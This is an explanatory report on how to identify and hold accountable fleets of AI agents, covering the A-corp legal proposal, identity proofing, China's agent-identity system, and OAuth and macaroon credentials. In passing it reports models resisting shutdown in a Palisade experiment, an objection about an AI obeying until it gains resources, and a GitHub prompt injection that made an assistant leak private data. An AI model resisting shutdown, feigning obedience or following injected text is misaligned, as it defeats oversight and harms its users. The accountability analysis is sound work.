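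Some of Arbel and colleagues' reasons are practical, since the principal may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or impossible to find. But they think the problem remains even when the principal is rich and easy to sue. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, punishing only Wal-Mart might help in cases where a manager had ordered the killings or better supervision would easily have prevented them. Usually, though, the company can't know what an employee is planning, so the employee is better placed to prevent the crime. Arbel and colleagues think principals are in a similar position with AI agents, because people use agents to avoid supervising every decision.

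Financial penalties can arguably deter an AI agent even if it doesn't fear punishment. If the agent needs money to reach its goal, a rule that takes money away for bad behaviour gives it a reason to behave. In an online simulation, readers can watch language models change their choices as the legal penalties change. This is some evidence that models take a penalty into account when they have read about it. It is weaker evidence about agents that expect nobody to catch them.

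A penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes or give her own money to Betty before a court can seize it, and the law can deter the pair only by punishing both. Thick identification therefore has to group agents by the goals they share.

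The boundaries between agents in a fleet are hard to draw. If one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen, they may compete for the same budget, or each may be satisfied if any flight gets booked. Agents from different companies can pursue one goal together. An agent's model, instructions and memory can all change over time, and there may be no clear point at which it becomes a different agent. Researchers can't reliably identify a model's goals by examining its internals, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

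Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade found that models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when they were told in their instructions that the computer held their only copy. Perhaps those models treated a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, or the extra sentence may just have drawn attention to the shutdown.

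If all 5,000 instances were numbered, the carrier could tell which copy made a booking, but the numbers wouldn't provide thick identity. All 5,000 might count as one agent, or a dozen of them might be part of the same agent as instances that another operator runs.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company instead of trying to work out which instances share goals. People would own this algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. To form one, its owners would have to disclose who they are.

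An AI manager would hold the company's private key and could issue narrower credentials to other AIs. One instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A public registry would list the company's public keys and could also list limits, such as a maximum of $10,000 or a final date. The carrier would check an instance's signature against the registry without needing to know whether it had dealt with that instance before.

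This would provide thin identity, because the signature leads to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owners. The credential wouldn't have to name the owners, much as a shop can accept a bank card without learning everything the bank knows about the cardholder.

Thick identity is supposed to follow from an A-corp's need for money. The law would treat everything signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. If the manager gave wide powers to an AI with different goals, it could lose the money that pays for its own computing, so it would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and those that survived would tend to pursue consistent goals, without any official having to count the AIs inside.

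Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt this voluntarily. A pedestrian injured by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to ask for its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and businesses to check the registration.

#### Objections to the A-corp

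Some legal scholars deny that AIs need their own legal standing. Jack Balkin argues that the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy the agents. Maarten Herbosch thinks that agents still consult people too often to justify legal personhood, a view that Arbel and colleagues consider out of date.

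The Wal-Mart comparison also fits some agents better than others. Unlike an employee, an instance that runs for six minutes will be gone by the time the case comes to court. Only something that lasts, such as the A-corp or an AI manager that expects to keep running it, can lose money later. Even then, the threat works only if the AI has something to lose. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that human owners may not want an AI to spend the company's money on its own goals, and might take the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp would find it worthwhile to pay their AIs a kind of salary, but this is untested because no such market exists.

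Limited liability could also weaken thin identity. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had invested, so a carrier with a large claim against an A-corp that holds 500 dollars would know whom to sue but still not get its money. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want judges to do this readily with A-corps.

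A more basic worry is that the scheme gives property to systems nobody fully controls. An AI might behave well until it had enough resources to stop obeying, and A-corps would help it acquire them. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue one. This reply assumes that courts could still enforce their orders, which is the point in dispute. Successful A-corps might also come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will otherwise probably go to a few technology companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and share out the proceeds.

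Lynn LoPucki would ban companies run by algorithms because LoPucki thinks they would be useful mainly for crime. LoPucki also fears they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think access to American markets and computing power would give regulators enough leverage.

For someone designing a verification scheme, the most pressing objection is that AIs could create new A-corps as easily as new instances. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to prevent this, and note that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But unlike AT&T, which benefits from a name people recognise, a fraudster benefits from using many names and abandoning each when it gets a bad reputation. At $5 each, 5,000 A-corps would cost $25,000, which might be a reasonable investment for a large fraud, but at $1,000 each they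 would cost $5 million.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the infrastructure for A-corps doesn't exist yet. The nearest precedents they cite are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed partly by software. For now, the carrier needs a contract with the importer or another existing legal person.

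## Verifying the person or organisation behind the agents

Before the carrier signs a contract with the importer, someone has to do the identity proofing and link the result to a key. Whoever does the checking, the steps are much the same:

1. The applicant claims an identity, such as a name and date of birth or a company registration number.
2. The verifier looks for that identity in a record it trusts, such as a passport or a company register.
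3. The verifier checks that the applicant is the person in the record, or may act for the company in it.
4. The applicant creates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key.
5. The verifier signs a certificate connecting the public key to the identity.

The importer can then sign a statement for each new agent without going back to the verifier. A computer can sign 5,000 of these statements in a few seconds at most.

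A shared verifier can check the importer on the carriers' behalf. If the importer deals with 50 carriers, this saves 49 checks, but all 50 carriers then have to decide whether they trust the verifier. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) identifies this trust decision as a weak point in many current systems, which rely on hand-kept lists of approved parties and manually registered keys. The foundation wants recognised authorities to publish signed information about issuers and their keys, and services to refuse any request whose chain of signatures they can't verify. Its example is OpenID Federation, its own standard.

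Many firms skip this procedure and give their agents an employee's password. Members of the OpenID Foundation report that private equity firms' AI assistants read confidential merger documents under a partner's login, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Even if the partner and the adjuster were carefully verified, the logs can't show whether the person or the agent acted. The foundation's main recommendation is therefore to give agents their own credentials, linked both to the software and to the person or organisation they act for.

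### Identity checks for people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides identity proofing into three stages, which correspond to the first three steps above. *Resolution* narrows the claim to one person, *validation* checks that the evidence is genuine, and *verification* checks that the applicant is that person. Online, the applicant usually photographs a passport or identity card and records a short video of their face. Software compares the face in the video with the photo on the document and looks for signs of a mask or a replayed recording. This typically takes a few minutes and costs the service a dollar or two.

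A government can also run one identity service for everybody. The Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025, sets the rules for China's service. The service uses a person's official identity document to issue a "network number", which is a string of letters and digits with no readable personal details, and a "network certificate" that carries the number. A website can use these to confirm that a user is a real person without receiving the user's name.

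People without a recognised document can't use either kind of check. Facial checks also wrongly reject some people, and research has found that face recognition makes more errors with some demographic groups than with others. Such an error is more serious when people are checked only once, because someone wrongly rejected can't get credentials for any agent and loses access to every service that requires them.

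### Company registers and the verifiable LEI

To verify a company, the verifier looks it up in the official register of the country where it was founded. Anyone can copy a registration number and a director's name from the register, so the verifier also has to confirm that the applicant is that director or has the company's permission. Countries differ in how much they check the information in their registers. Britain only began requiring directors to prove their identity in November 2025.

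A carrier with customers in 60 countries would have to learn how 60 registers work. The *legal entity identifier* (LEI), a 20-character code for an organisation, saves it some of this work. Governments introduced the LEI after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. The importer applies to an approved issuer, which checks the company's details against the local register and publishes them in a free worldwide database. An LEI usually costs less than 100 dollars a year, and the importer has to renew it annually so that an issuer checks the details again.

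An LEI is as easy to copy as a registration number. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), the non-profit organisation that oversees the system, has therefore created a signed version called the *verifiable LEI*, or vLEI. To get one, the importer goes through these steps:

1. It obtains an ordinary LEI, chooses the people who will represent it and applies to a company that GLEIF has authorised to issue vLEIs.
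2. The issuer checks the representatives' identities and meets them in a live video call, where they show that they control their keys.
3. The issuer signs a credential that links the importer's LEI to those keys.
4. The representatives can then approve further credentials for people in particular roles, such as the finance director.

When an importer's finance director signs a contract using a verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI), a carrier follows the signatures back to the importer, then to the vLEI's issuer, and then to the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF). The carrier has to trust only GLEIF's key in advance. A vLEI takes longer to issue than an ordinary LEI because it requires a live call.

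GLEIF designed the role credentials for people, so an agent needs one more signed statement at the end of the chain. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among several organisations trying to show what authority an agent has as well as who is behind it.

Only a few million organisations have an LEI, and they mostly got it because financial rules require it. Many small firms have never needed one, and a private person who wants an agent to book a holiday can't get an LEI. The carrier would probably have to accept ordinary register checks as well, or it would turn away much of its business.

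### Proof of personhood

A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a unique human without revealing who they are. It is meant to stop a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many people to gain votes, money or free trials.

The issuer's main difficulty is making sure that nobody gets two credentials. World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, scans a person's irises with a device called the Orb, turns the image into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Other methods avoid biometrics. At a *pseudonym party*, people meet in person and each leaves with one credential. Every location holds its party at the same time, so nobody can attend two. The Idena network has all its members solve visual puzzles within the same two-minute window, which is too short for one person to solve two sets. Puzzles now look like the weakest of these methods, since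 AI systems can already solve many tests that only humans were meant to pass.

Biometric methods have a different problem. A passport check compares a face with one photograph, but a uniqueness check compares a newcomer with everyone who has enrolled. If two different people match by mistake with probability *f*, and *N* people have enrolled, then as long as the result is small:

chance that a newcomer wrongly matches someone ≈ *N* × *f*

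If *f* is one in a billion and 100 million people are enrolled, the system would turn away about one newcomer in ten as a duplicate.

Once enrolled, a person can use the credential without being recognised from one service to the next. The person's phone holds a secret number *s*, and a public list contains a fingerprint of every member's secret. When the person visits a shop, the phone calculates

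*n* = H(*s*, name of the shop)

where H is a hash function, a fixed procedure whose output nobody can practically reverse. The phone sends *n* to the shop with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that it knows one of the secrets on the list and calculated *n* from it. The proof doesn't reveal which secret. The same person always produces the same *n* at the same shop, and a different one at every other shop.

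If someone sends 5,000 agents to claim a free trial, the shop receives the same identifying number 5,000 times and can grant one trial. The credential is less useful to the carrier, because its customer is a company and it needs to know whom to bill. The method also leaves out anyone who lives far from a scanning device, can't attend an event at a fixed time or can't see the puzzles.

### China's national agent-identity layer

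*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that combines a government identity check with a way of hiding the result. Its main operator is a joint venture in which the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, holds a majority stake. The paper's first author founded a company that helped build the system and owns part of the joint venture, and the other authors work for institutions involved in it.

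Suppose a shopkeeper wants to use an agent to order stock. The procedure has two phases. The shopkeeper goes through the identity check once:

1. The State Information Center's app sends the shopkeeper to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, the one that issues network numbers.
2. The ministry checks the shopkeeper's identity and face. It tells the State Information Center only that the check succeeded, and gives it a *pairwise reference*, a number that stands for the shopkeeper. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person.
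3. The State Information Center issues the shopkeeper a decentralised identifier without learning the name.

The shopkeeper then installs a connector, a program that the agents use to reach the identity system, and links each agent:

1. The agent creates a key pair, and the State Information Center registers the public key.
2. The State Information Center signs a credential connecting that key to the shopkeeper's identifier.
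3. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

When the agent contacts a wholesaler that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person or organisation stands behind it. The wholesaler keeps the proof but doesn't learn their identity. It can also choose to accept agents without proof. For companies, the identity check uses the national register of organisations. The paper focuses on individuals because a company's identity is mostly public.

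He and colleagues call the arrangement *split-knowledge binding*, because no single organisation has the complete link from agent to person.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference and the person's name | Any record of the person's agents |
| State Information Center | The reference and the agents' keys and addresses | The person's name |
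| China Internet Network Information Center | The agents' addresses and public keys | The reference and the name |
| Wholesaler | The agent's address and the requests it made | The reference and the name |

To identify the shopkeeper, a legal authority first orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference, then orders the ministry to say whose reference it is. Only the legal authority ever knows both which reference belongs to the agent and whose it is.

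#### How the design copes with a fleet

People must deliberately link each agent to themselves, which is meant to make them accept responsibility knowingly. If linking one agent took ten seconds, linking 5,000 would take the shopkeeper almost 14 hours.

Sub-agents that share their parent's connector inherit the parent's credential and private key, so they need no linkage step. But nobody can tell from a signature which of them acted, which He and colleagues list as a limitation. A large user could compromise by linking 50 parents that each run 100 sub-agents, which would make it possible to trace a bad order to a group of about 100 copies.

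The design also assumes that principals run agents on their own computers or in their own cloud. The importer's agents run on an operator's servers, alongside those of other customers, and the paper has no procedure for that case.

#### Whether it has launched

He and colleagues wrote in July that the system was built, that internal tests were under way and that it would launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. By early December there seems to have been no public announcement of a launch, though the system may have started without one. No measurements have appeared. In their paper, they set no date for publishing results and warned that some of the figures are government data.

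The plan for those results is at least a good one. He and his colleagues have promised counts or rough ranges for the number of agents and principals, the cases of misuse and the number of times authorities traced someone, as well as an honest account of at least one failure. They also committed in advance not to treat zero traces as a success, since that could mean that few people were using the system.

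Two other Chinese schemes did start during this period and are easy to confuse with this one. At a ceremony reported in July, officials issued a first batch of more than 2,000 identity codes for agents in important industries, according to CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Each agent gets a unique code, but "agent" here may mean a product rather than a running copy. If every copy needed its own code, the first batch would cover less than half of the importer's ten-minute fleet.

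The other scheme is a registration network run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Trials began in Beijing, then in Xiamen on 18 September. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) compares the network to giving agents identity cards and an address book, and reports that one aim is to save companies from repeating the same checks. The network has since opened to outside applicants, still as a trial, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. None of these reports gives the time verification takes or the number of principals registered.

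### How much the other side should see

Suppose someone asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of a medicine, and the agent starts 40 copies that each ask one pharmacy. If every copy has to give its principal's name, all 40 pharmacies learn who takes the medicine, though only one makes the sale. A person making the same enquiries by phone would probably give a name only when placing the order.

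#### Showing the principal to everyone

The simplest design still has advantages, because a carrier that knows the importer's name can bill the importer, refuse its agents if it has cheated before and warn other carriers. According to He and colleagues, companies selling agent identity systems mostly treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, although some of those systems reveal the principal to the operator rather than to every service.

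The Chinese design makes all this harder, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If a wholesaler bans a dishonest agent, the agent's owner can link a new one and come back. Someone defrauded by an agent can't find out who is responsible without persuading the authorities to start a trace. The State Information Center can cut off all of one person's agents without knowing that person's name, but only when an authorised government agency asks, and the rules on who may ask and how to appeal are unfinished.

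#### Hiding the principal unless the law asks

In return, the pharmacies hold no names that they could sell or lose in a data breach. A thief would have to break into both the State Information Center and the ministry's service to match names to agents. A single database wouldn't give that protection, even with strict access rules.

If the pharmacies compared their records, they could still see that one agent had asked all 40 of them about the same medicine, because an agent has the same address everywhere and any sub-agents share its key. An agent that books appointments for one household may also reveal its owner through those bookings. The State Information Center files all of a person's agents under one reference, so it can assemble a profile of everything that person has registered, and a single legal order would link that profile to a name.

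The main objection is that the same state controls both agencies. He et al. acknowledge in their abstract that "a state empowered to compel both agencies can re-identify", and add that the Chinese authorities can lawfully do so. Legal rules restrain improper requests, but there is no technical barrier to them. The system doesn't notify the person being traced. Each agency may log its own half of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs.

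The paper is inconsistent on that last point. It withdraws the claim that every trace can be audited, but later lists auditable tracing as a point in the system's favour when comparing it with a European alternative. Two separate logs are better than none, but a court would need access to both to notice that someone was tracing people in bulk.

A *threshold* scheme would give stronger protection. It divides the power to reveal a name among *n* holders, at least *k* of whom must act together to use it. With five holders and a threshold of three, two corrupt officials could not reveal a name on their own. He and colleagues concede that this resists abuse better than their design. They rejected it because it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, and because a legitimate trace would fail whenever too few holders were available. They also expect that the state would appoint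 the holders. That would weaken the scheme a great deal, but it is a political choice, and the mathematics works equally well if some holders are courts or bodies outside the government.

#### Letting the user decide

The European Union's digital identity wallet is an app that holds a person's official credentials and lets them choose what to reveal. A user could prove to pharmacies that they are an adult without giving a name, and identify themselves only to the pharmacy they order from.

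He and colleagues object that a user may choose to reveal nothing, which makes accountability voluntary. A pharmacy or carrier can reduce this problem by refusing to deal with anyone who withholds the information it needs. Their stronger practical objection is that an agent may make thousands of requests, too many for anyone to decide separately what to reveal in each. The user would have to set rules in advance, and a badly chosen rule would apply to the whole fleet. There is also no built-in way to trace an uncooperative user.

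The wallet's privacy also depends on institutions. In the credential formats it currently uses, the issuer signs a credential once and the wallet shows the same signature every time. An issuer that obtained a pharmacy's records could recognise its own signature and look up whose credential it was. EU law forbids this tracking without the user's permission, but the technology doesn't prevent it.

#### Choosing between them

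He and colleagues would choose a design by asking whom the principal has most reason to fear. If the main danger is companies that exploit personal data, hiding the name from businesses makes sense. If the main danger is the state, the user should stay in control. Where courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, they advise "do not deploy escrow here". *Escrow* is their term for leaving the names with the state.

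They decline to judge whether China passes this test, saying that would take a legal analysis outside their expertise. They also set out the harshest reading of their own system, in which the state can see the whole agent economy and people have privacy only from businesses. They respond that linking an agent is voluntary, no business can learn the name behind it, and neither agency can learn it alone, but none of this helps someone whose main worry is the government.

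The test also gives different results for different principals. There is little reason to hide the importer's identity, since it is already in a public register and the carrier has to bill the importer. The patient has much more to lose from being identified.

A carrier abroad may not be able to use the Chinese credential at all, because countries have not yet agreed to recognise one another's agent identities. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries.

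### What official bodies ask for

Most official documents on agent identity are guidance. China's order on the national identity service is binding, but it governs how the service treats people and doesn't require anyone to register an agent. According to He and colleagues, no Chinese law currently requires principals to link their agents through the new system. Pressure to link them will grow if more services demand proof of who is behind an agent.

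The identity codes issued in July come from a set of seven national standards, GB/Z 185-2026, which CCTV News describes as guidance. The standards cover identity codes and identity management, as well as how agents describe their abilities, find one another and call tools. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the government hopes to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) presents the standards as a response to the large number of agents that now have to work together across different systems. In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a broader policy document on agents, according to the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions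 on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The document sets policy but is not a law.

In the United States, NIST has asked the public for information about the security of AI agents, but this request imposes no duties. The OpenID Foundation's call for separate agent credentials was a reply to the request, not NIST's own position. NIST's older guidelines on identity proofing apply to federal agencies' online services, though private companies often follow them voluntarily.

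US intelligence agencies want identities for agents on government networks. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August that agencies still had no common system for this, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office has paid for a shared identity service and planned to begin pilots in the autumn. These are one official's plans for government systems and don't oblige private firms to identify their agents.

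Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and to tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone remains accountable.

The binding duties that matter most to a service today come from older rules about customers. A bank has to identify whoever opens an account, whether a person or an agent fills in the form. A freight carrier may have no such duty when it books an ordinary crate, and can then decide how much proof to demand.

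## Giving each instance a credential and checking it on arrival

Once verified, the importer holds a private key and a certificate that connects the key to its name. It shouldn't give its agents that key, because anyone who hijacked the instance booking crate 17 could then sign contracts in the importer's name.

The instance gets a weaker credential, usually in two parts. A short-lived certificate identifies the running software, and a token identifies the party the instance acts for and lists what the instance may do.

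### Identifying software by where it runs

A new instance needs a secret to prove what it is, and someone has to protect that secret during delivery. If the operator stores a password in the container's files, every copy starts with the same password, and anyone who obtains the files has it too.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving running programs an identity without delivering a secret first. SPIRE is software that implements it. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a central server signs the identities and a helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.) The process works like this:

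1. An administrator registers a name and the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as running from a particular container image under a particular account.
2. The instance opens a connection to the helper on its own machine, without presenting a password.
3. The helper gets the process's details from the operating system, then looks up its container, image and account.
4. The helper compares what it finds with the registered conditions.
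5. If they match, the server signs a certificate containing the name.

A guide from the software vendor Evertrust describes the last four steps. The server also has to verify that the machine is genuine, since a thief could run a false helper. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, explains that SPIFFE therefore checks both the machine and how the program got there.

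The certificates don't last long. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), they expire after one hour and the software renews them automatically. An instance that runs for six minutes would need only one.

The registered conditions determine whether two copies get different names. If the only conditions are the image and the account, all 5,000 of the importer's instances get the same name. The administrator could register every instance separately, but SPIRE suits programs that people deploy and leave running. Red Hat decided against issuing a SPIFFE certificate to each user because users log in and out too often, and sub-agents that run for six minutes come and go even faster.

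Like an attestation fingerprint, the certificate does not show what the instance's task is or whom it acts for. Otsuka and colleagues describe this kind of identity as covering the container but not its content.

### Recording whom an instance acts for

The name of the party an instance acts for usually comes in an OAuth token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can send one token to an authorisation server and get back a different one for the next service.

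The new token can work in two ways. With *impersonation*, it names only the user, so the carrier can't distinguish the agent from the employee who started it. With delegation, it names both. To get a delegation token, the importer's freight agent sends one token that identifies the employee and another that identifies itself. The server checks both and signs a new token, which might contain these fields:

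| Field | Value in the example | What the carrier learns |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The importer's authorisation server | Who signed the token |
| sub (subject) | The employee who ordered the shipments | On whose behalf the agent acts |
| act (actor) | The freight agent, instance 17 | Who is making the request |
| aud (audience) | The carrier | Where the token is valid |
| scope | Request prices, make bookings | What the instance may do |
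| exp (expiry) | 10:06 | When the token stops working |

The carrier can connect the issuer to the importer through the company's certificate or a contract. It should reject a token with another carrier's name in the audience field, because otherwise a dishonest carrier could reuse the tokens it receives elsewhere.

If instance 17 starts a sub-agent, the server can issue another token that names the sub-agent as the actor and lists instance 17 inside the actor field as the previous actor. The nested names record the chain of delegation. But Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. Under this rule, a carrier that has blocked instance 17 still admits a sub-agent that instance 17 started, as long as the sub-agent's own token is acceptable.

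The standard also lacks common rules for checking such a chain across several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats. Some disclose the whole chain. Others disclose part of it or only the current actor, which would help a company that doesn't want outsiders to see how its agents are organised.

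Even when a token names only two parties, their roles can be reversed. In Red Hat's demonstration, an employee called Alice asks an agent to summarise a document, and the resulting token has the agent as the subject and Alice as the actor. The published standard, by Jones and colleagues, puts them the other way round. A service that followed it would conclude that Alice was working for the agent, and might apply the agent's limits to the wrong party. Red Hat presents the work as exploratory, so the reversal may never reach a product, but it supports McGuinness's argument in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that services need one consistent way to record who is acting.

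A better feature of the demonstration is the separate program that intercepts each request and exchanges the token, so the agent's code contains no login procedure. Each service also checks the caller's SPIFFE certificate, so a thief can't use a stolen token without one. Even a hijacked service with a certificate can't forge a token.

### Narrowing a credential without asking the issuer

With token exchange, the authorisation server has to issue a new token whenever an instance passes on part of its authority. The importer's fleet would need about 8.3 tokens a second, which isn't many, but no new sub-agent could get one while the server was down. An alternative is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone.

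Researchers at Google published one such design, the *macaroon*, in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a text and produces a short number called a tag. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag, but it is impractical to produce the right tag for a new text without the key, or to work out the key from a tag.

Suppose the carrier creates a secret key *K* for the importer's account and tells nobody else what it is. It calculates the first tag from an identifier for the account, *id*, and gives the importer the identifier and the tag:

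*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

Whoever holds the token can add a restriction by using the current tag as the key for the next one:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ, restriction)

The importer wants instance 17 to spend no more than 2,000 dollars on a booking. It calculates

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most 2,000 dollars")

and gives the instance the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. Instance 17 then starts a sub-agent to book a small van and lowers the limit:

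*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most 500 dollars")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂, and sends them to the carrier with its booking. The carrier starts from *K* and repeats the three calculations. If the result equals *s*₂, nobody has removed or altered a restriction. The carrier then checks the booking against both restrictions, so it accepts a van for 450 dollars and rejects one for 800.

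The sub-agent might try to delete the 500-dollar limit. The carrier would then expect the tag *s*₁, which the sub-agent doesn't have and can't calculate from *s*₂. Changing 500 to 5,000 fails for the same reason, because the new tag would also have to be calculated from *s*₁. The sub-agent can add a third restriction that reads "at most 10,000 dollars", but this achieves nothing, since a booking has to satisfy all three and the lowest limit still applies:

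highest permitted booking = min(2,000, 500, 10,000) = 500 dollars

The limit applies to each booking separately, so if the sub-agent makes ten bookings at 450 dollars each, all ten pass unless the carrier keeps a running total. The same is true if instance 17 copies the token to 100 sub-agents.

The carrier knows *K*, so it could have made any of these tokens itself. The carrier can therefore trust a macaroon, but the macaroon wouldn't prove to a court that the importer ordered the van. The importer also needs a different macaroon from each of its 50 carriers. Designs based on public-key signatures, such as the one Prakash tested, avoid both problems.

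A macaroon on its own is as easy to steal as a password, so the importer would normally add an expiry time and tie the token to a key that the instance holds.

Narrow credentials are especially useful for agents because strangers can hijack them with text. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram describes a May 2025 demonstration in which a malicious message on GitHub, a site for sharing code, made an AI assistant copy data from its user's private projects. Kalyanasundaram thinks single-purpose tokens would have limited the damage. The assistant would still have obeyed the stranger, but a token for one public project wouldn't have given it access to the private ones.

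### One shared key or many separate ones

Many organisations don't yet give their agents their own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are long passwords for software, and that only 21.9% treat agents as separate parties with their own identity.

A shared key is easy to set up and may be good enough for agents that only read public information. Kalyanasundaram suggests matching the strength of the credential to the risk: a shared secret for low-risk agents in a controlled environment, certificates and private keys for more sensitive work, and an additional check, often a person's approval, for the riskiest actions.

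If 5,000 instances share a key, a thief can get it by breaking into any one of them. The importer then has to replace the key everywhere, which interrupts the uncompromised instances too. If each instance has its own key, the same theft exposes only one instance.

If each instance has its own key, the carrier needs a way to learn all of them. The operator could publish all 5,000 public keys in one file, which would be only about a megabyte. But the file would lack the key of any instance started after the carrier downloaded it, and at 8.3 arrivals a second the carrier would be downloading it constantly. The operator can more easily publish one long-lasting key and use it to sign a short statement for each instance's key. The carrier then checks two signatures per request and rarely needs to download anything.

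### How Microsoft groups agents

Microsoft has built a version of this grouping into Entra, the service many companies use to manage employees' accounts. Entra Agent ID separates the template for a kind of agent, called a *blueprint*, from the identities created from it. According to Microsoft, the blueprint holds the credentials, and an administrator can attach permissions and access rules to it that apply to all of its identities.

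An agent identity can have further permissions of its own, but it has no password or key. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes how a program gets a token for such an identity. The program first presents the blueprint's credential and names the identity it wants. Entra returns an intermediate token, which the program exchanges for one that lets it act as that identity.

Microsoft advises customers to create far fewer identities than they have running copies. Its planning guide recommends one blueprint for each group of agents that share the same runtime, secrets, files and network, because an attacker who breaks into one can be assumed to reach the rest. Each distinct role within a blueprint gets its own identity. The importer might have one identity for comparing prices, one for booking and one for paying invoices, and run all 5,000 instances under those three.

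Copies of the same agent share an identity because Microsoft believes separate ones would add management work without making the logs more useful. It also advises against creating an identity for every meeting or document when there are many of them, and suggests that the application record a session number instead. Customers can create a temporary identity for a single task and delete it afterwards, but this adds an unpredictable delay. Microsoft warns in its FAQ that requests to create several linked objects in quick succession sometimes fail and must be repeated. It also limits other companies' management software to 250 identities per blueprint in some cases, so a firm that wanted a separate identity for each of 5,000 instances could need 20 blueprints.

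Microsoft's best-practice advice elsewhere is less clear. It says to give each "agent instance" a unique identity, but "instance" there seems to mean a separately configured agent rather than a running copy. Microsoft's advice on copies is sensible for identical programs. It fits sub-agents less well, because each may have its own instructions, and the booking agent that Solo.io's engineers would want to investigate would look like all the others. A session number would distinguish it only if the application records the number reliably and the carrier can see it or ask for it.

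Keeping the credential in one place also makes it more valuable to steal. Datadog found that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every identity created from it. If a software company publishes a blueprint that many customers use, an attacker who can add a credential to it can reach the agents in all of those customers' systems.

### The state of the IETF drafts

Most companies building such systems rely on IETF standards, some of which are unfinished. The WIMSE working group, which develops identity standards for programs that run across several systems, adopted the general draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By September it had replaced the draft with a version under a new name. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the original March draft rejected fixed API keys as a way to identify agents and required each agent to have exactly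 one identifier.

A separate working group deals with how websites recognise automated visitors. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the group's main proposal, usually called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Exchanging tokens and recording the actor | Published standard |
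| Kasselman and colleagues | Combining existing standards for agents | Replaced by a working-group draft |
| Meunier and Major | Signing requests to websites | Working-group draft |
| Prasad and colleagues | Checking a chain of delegations | Proposal from individuals |
| McGuinness | Recording the actor consistently | Proposal from an individual |

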